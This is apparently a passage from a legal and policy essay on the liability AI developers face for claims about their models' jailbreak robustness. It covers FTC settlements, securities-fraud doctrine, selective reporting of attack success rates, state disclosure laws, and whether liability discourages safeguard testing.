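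By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed a clear definition of "severe" and about 300,000 independent, correctly checked summaries with no severe errors to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. A developer that reports an attack success rate likewise needs a clear definition of a successful attack and enough independent, correctly checked attempts to support the rate.

In an April 2025 case, the FTC challenged Workado for advertising that its tool was 98% accurate at detecting text written by AI. According to the FTC, the company had developed the underlying model mainly for academic writing, and independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general text. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims when it makes them, and to keep that evidence. A developer could make a similar mistake by testing its model only against easy attacks, such as single-message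 ones, and then claiming that it resists jailbreaks in general.

None of these cases involved jailbreaks, and all three ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the evidence was adequate. But they suggest that regulators expect a company to test the specific ability it advertises. Under that approach, a claim that "no known attack works" would be hard to defend, while "none of these 500 attacks worked on version 4.1" would be much safer.

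### When a robustness claim could mislead investors

American securities law prohibits a company from making false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of its shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue for fraud usually must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. These rules apply to private companies as well as listed ones.

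Most individual attack success rates probably aren't material to a company with many products. But a claim about a flagship model's safeguards could be, especially if the developer can't sell the model without those safeguards. The Fable 5 export controls showed that a single reported jailbreak can take such a product off the market. If a developer told investors that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in its main product after its own security team had confirmed one, investors would have a strong argument that the statement misled them.

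The closest parallel may be the case against SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pursue fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. The statement described strong password and access controls, but the SEC alleged that employees knew of serious weaknesses. The judge dismissed claims over more general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

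The ruling suggests that a statement written for customers can also create liability to investors, and that a specific statement is riskier than a vague one. A court might treat "our safeguards are robust" as ordinary sales talk, but "no attack succeeded in 3,000 attempts" can be proved false. This difference in risk could encourage developers to replace useful figures with vague claims.

The rules are stricter when a company first lists its shares. Investors can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration document without proving that it knew the statement was false. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion in such a document may be misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are strong" might therefore have to mention that its outside testers disagreed.

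### False numbers and selective ones

It is easier to punish a developer for publishing a false number than for selectively publishing a true one. In the earlier example, a developer tries five sets of attacks, with success rates of 2%, 6%, 10%, 25% and 57%. It could publish any of the statements below.

| Statement | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| "No set of attacks succeeded more than 2% of the time." | False. The developer's own records would prove it. |
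| "In our tests, attacks succeeded 2% of the time." | Probably misleading, because readers would take it to describe all the tests. |
| "The attacks in set A succeeded 2% of the time." | True. It may still mislead, but this is much harder to prove. |
| Nothing about any of the five tests | Usually lawful, unless a law requires the developer to disclose the results. |

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2024 in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*. It held that investors can't use the main rule against securities fraud to sue over pure silence, but can use it to sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what the company left out. A developer that says nothing about jailbreaks is therefore safer from such suits than one that publishes only its flattering results.

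Disclosure laws can make it unlawful for a developer to withhold evaluation results. California requires a large developer to summarise the results of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducts under its framework, so omitting one of those assessments could be a violation. But the developer writes the framework and may not count every red-teaming exercise as an assessment under it. A summary can also describe a bad result so vaguely that readers don't notice it.

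Even complete results can give different impressions depending on how a developer combines them. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, rewording each item in several ways and placing it in simulated work settings. They scored the models' safety from 0 to 100, first by averaging all the answers and then by counting only the worst answer to each item. The second method lowered the scores by 14 to 37 points. A developer that published only the average would be reporting a true number, and because averaging is a standard method, a prosecutor would find it hard to show that the choice was dishonest.

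Outsiders also need access to internal records to prove that a developer left something out. In the EU, the Commission can demand these records, and from 2028 Illinois auditors will be entitled to everything they reasonably need. In California, employees responsible for managing the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and developers may not retaliate against them. Employees may be the most likely source of evidence about an unpublished test, since few others would know it took place.

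### Whether liability discourages testing

The main objection to these penalties is that they could give developers a reason to learn less about their safeguards. A developer that tests its safeguards thoroughly creates records that a prosecutor or an investor's lawyer could use against it. If it never runs a test, or doesn't write down the result, it is harder to prove that it knew its claim was false. Developers could ignore reports from outside researchers for the same reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested that fear of liability is one reason some developers don't acknowledge jailbreak reports.

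Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may worry that outside evaluators working inside the company will uncover problems that create legal risk. They propose agreeing in advance on how to publish findings, redact sensitive information and respond if a court demands documents. The concern is plausible, but they don't measure how often it stops a developer from testing.

The law already limits, in some ways, what a developer can gain by not testing its safeguards. A company that advertises strong safeguards without testing them has no reasonable basis for the claim, so its lack of records would hurt its defense. The good-faith exceptions in the three state laws protect only statements that were also reasonable, and a claim would be hard to call reasonable if the developer had refused to look at evidence against it. A developer that tested carefully, reported the limits of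 its tests and was later proved wrong should be in a much stronger position.

All three state laws also require developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published documents. Illinois exempts incident reports and auditors' working papers held by state officials from public records requests, so developers can share awkward information with officials without automatically making it available to competitors and the press.

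These protections still leave a developer with little reason to correct an old claim. Announcing that its 2% figure should have been 9% helps customers but also gives the developer's critics evidence that the original claim was false. The state laws allow developers to amend incident reports, but they don't clearly protect a company that promptly corrects a safeguard claim.

American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, even if the aviation regulator later learns of the violation from another source. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes. Lawmakers could likewise waive or reduce penalties for a developer that corrects an honest mistake within a fixed period, preserves its records and publishes the corrected figure as prominently as the original. A developer that knew the true figure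 when it made the claim would get no protection.

The effect of a penalty depends on what triggers it, as with the suspension of Fable 5. The state bans mostly punish false statements, not the jailbreak itself, so accepting a jailbreak report and disclosing it would usually reduce a developer's legal risk. But a developer might still fear that customers or investors will sue over the jailbreak.
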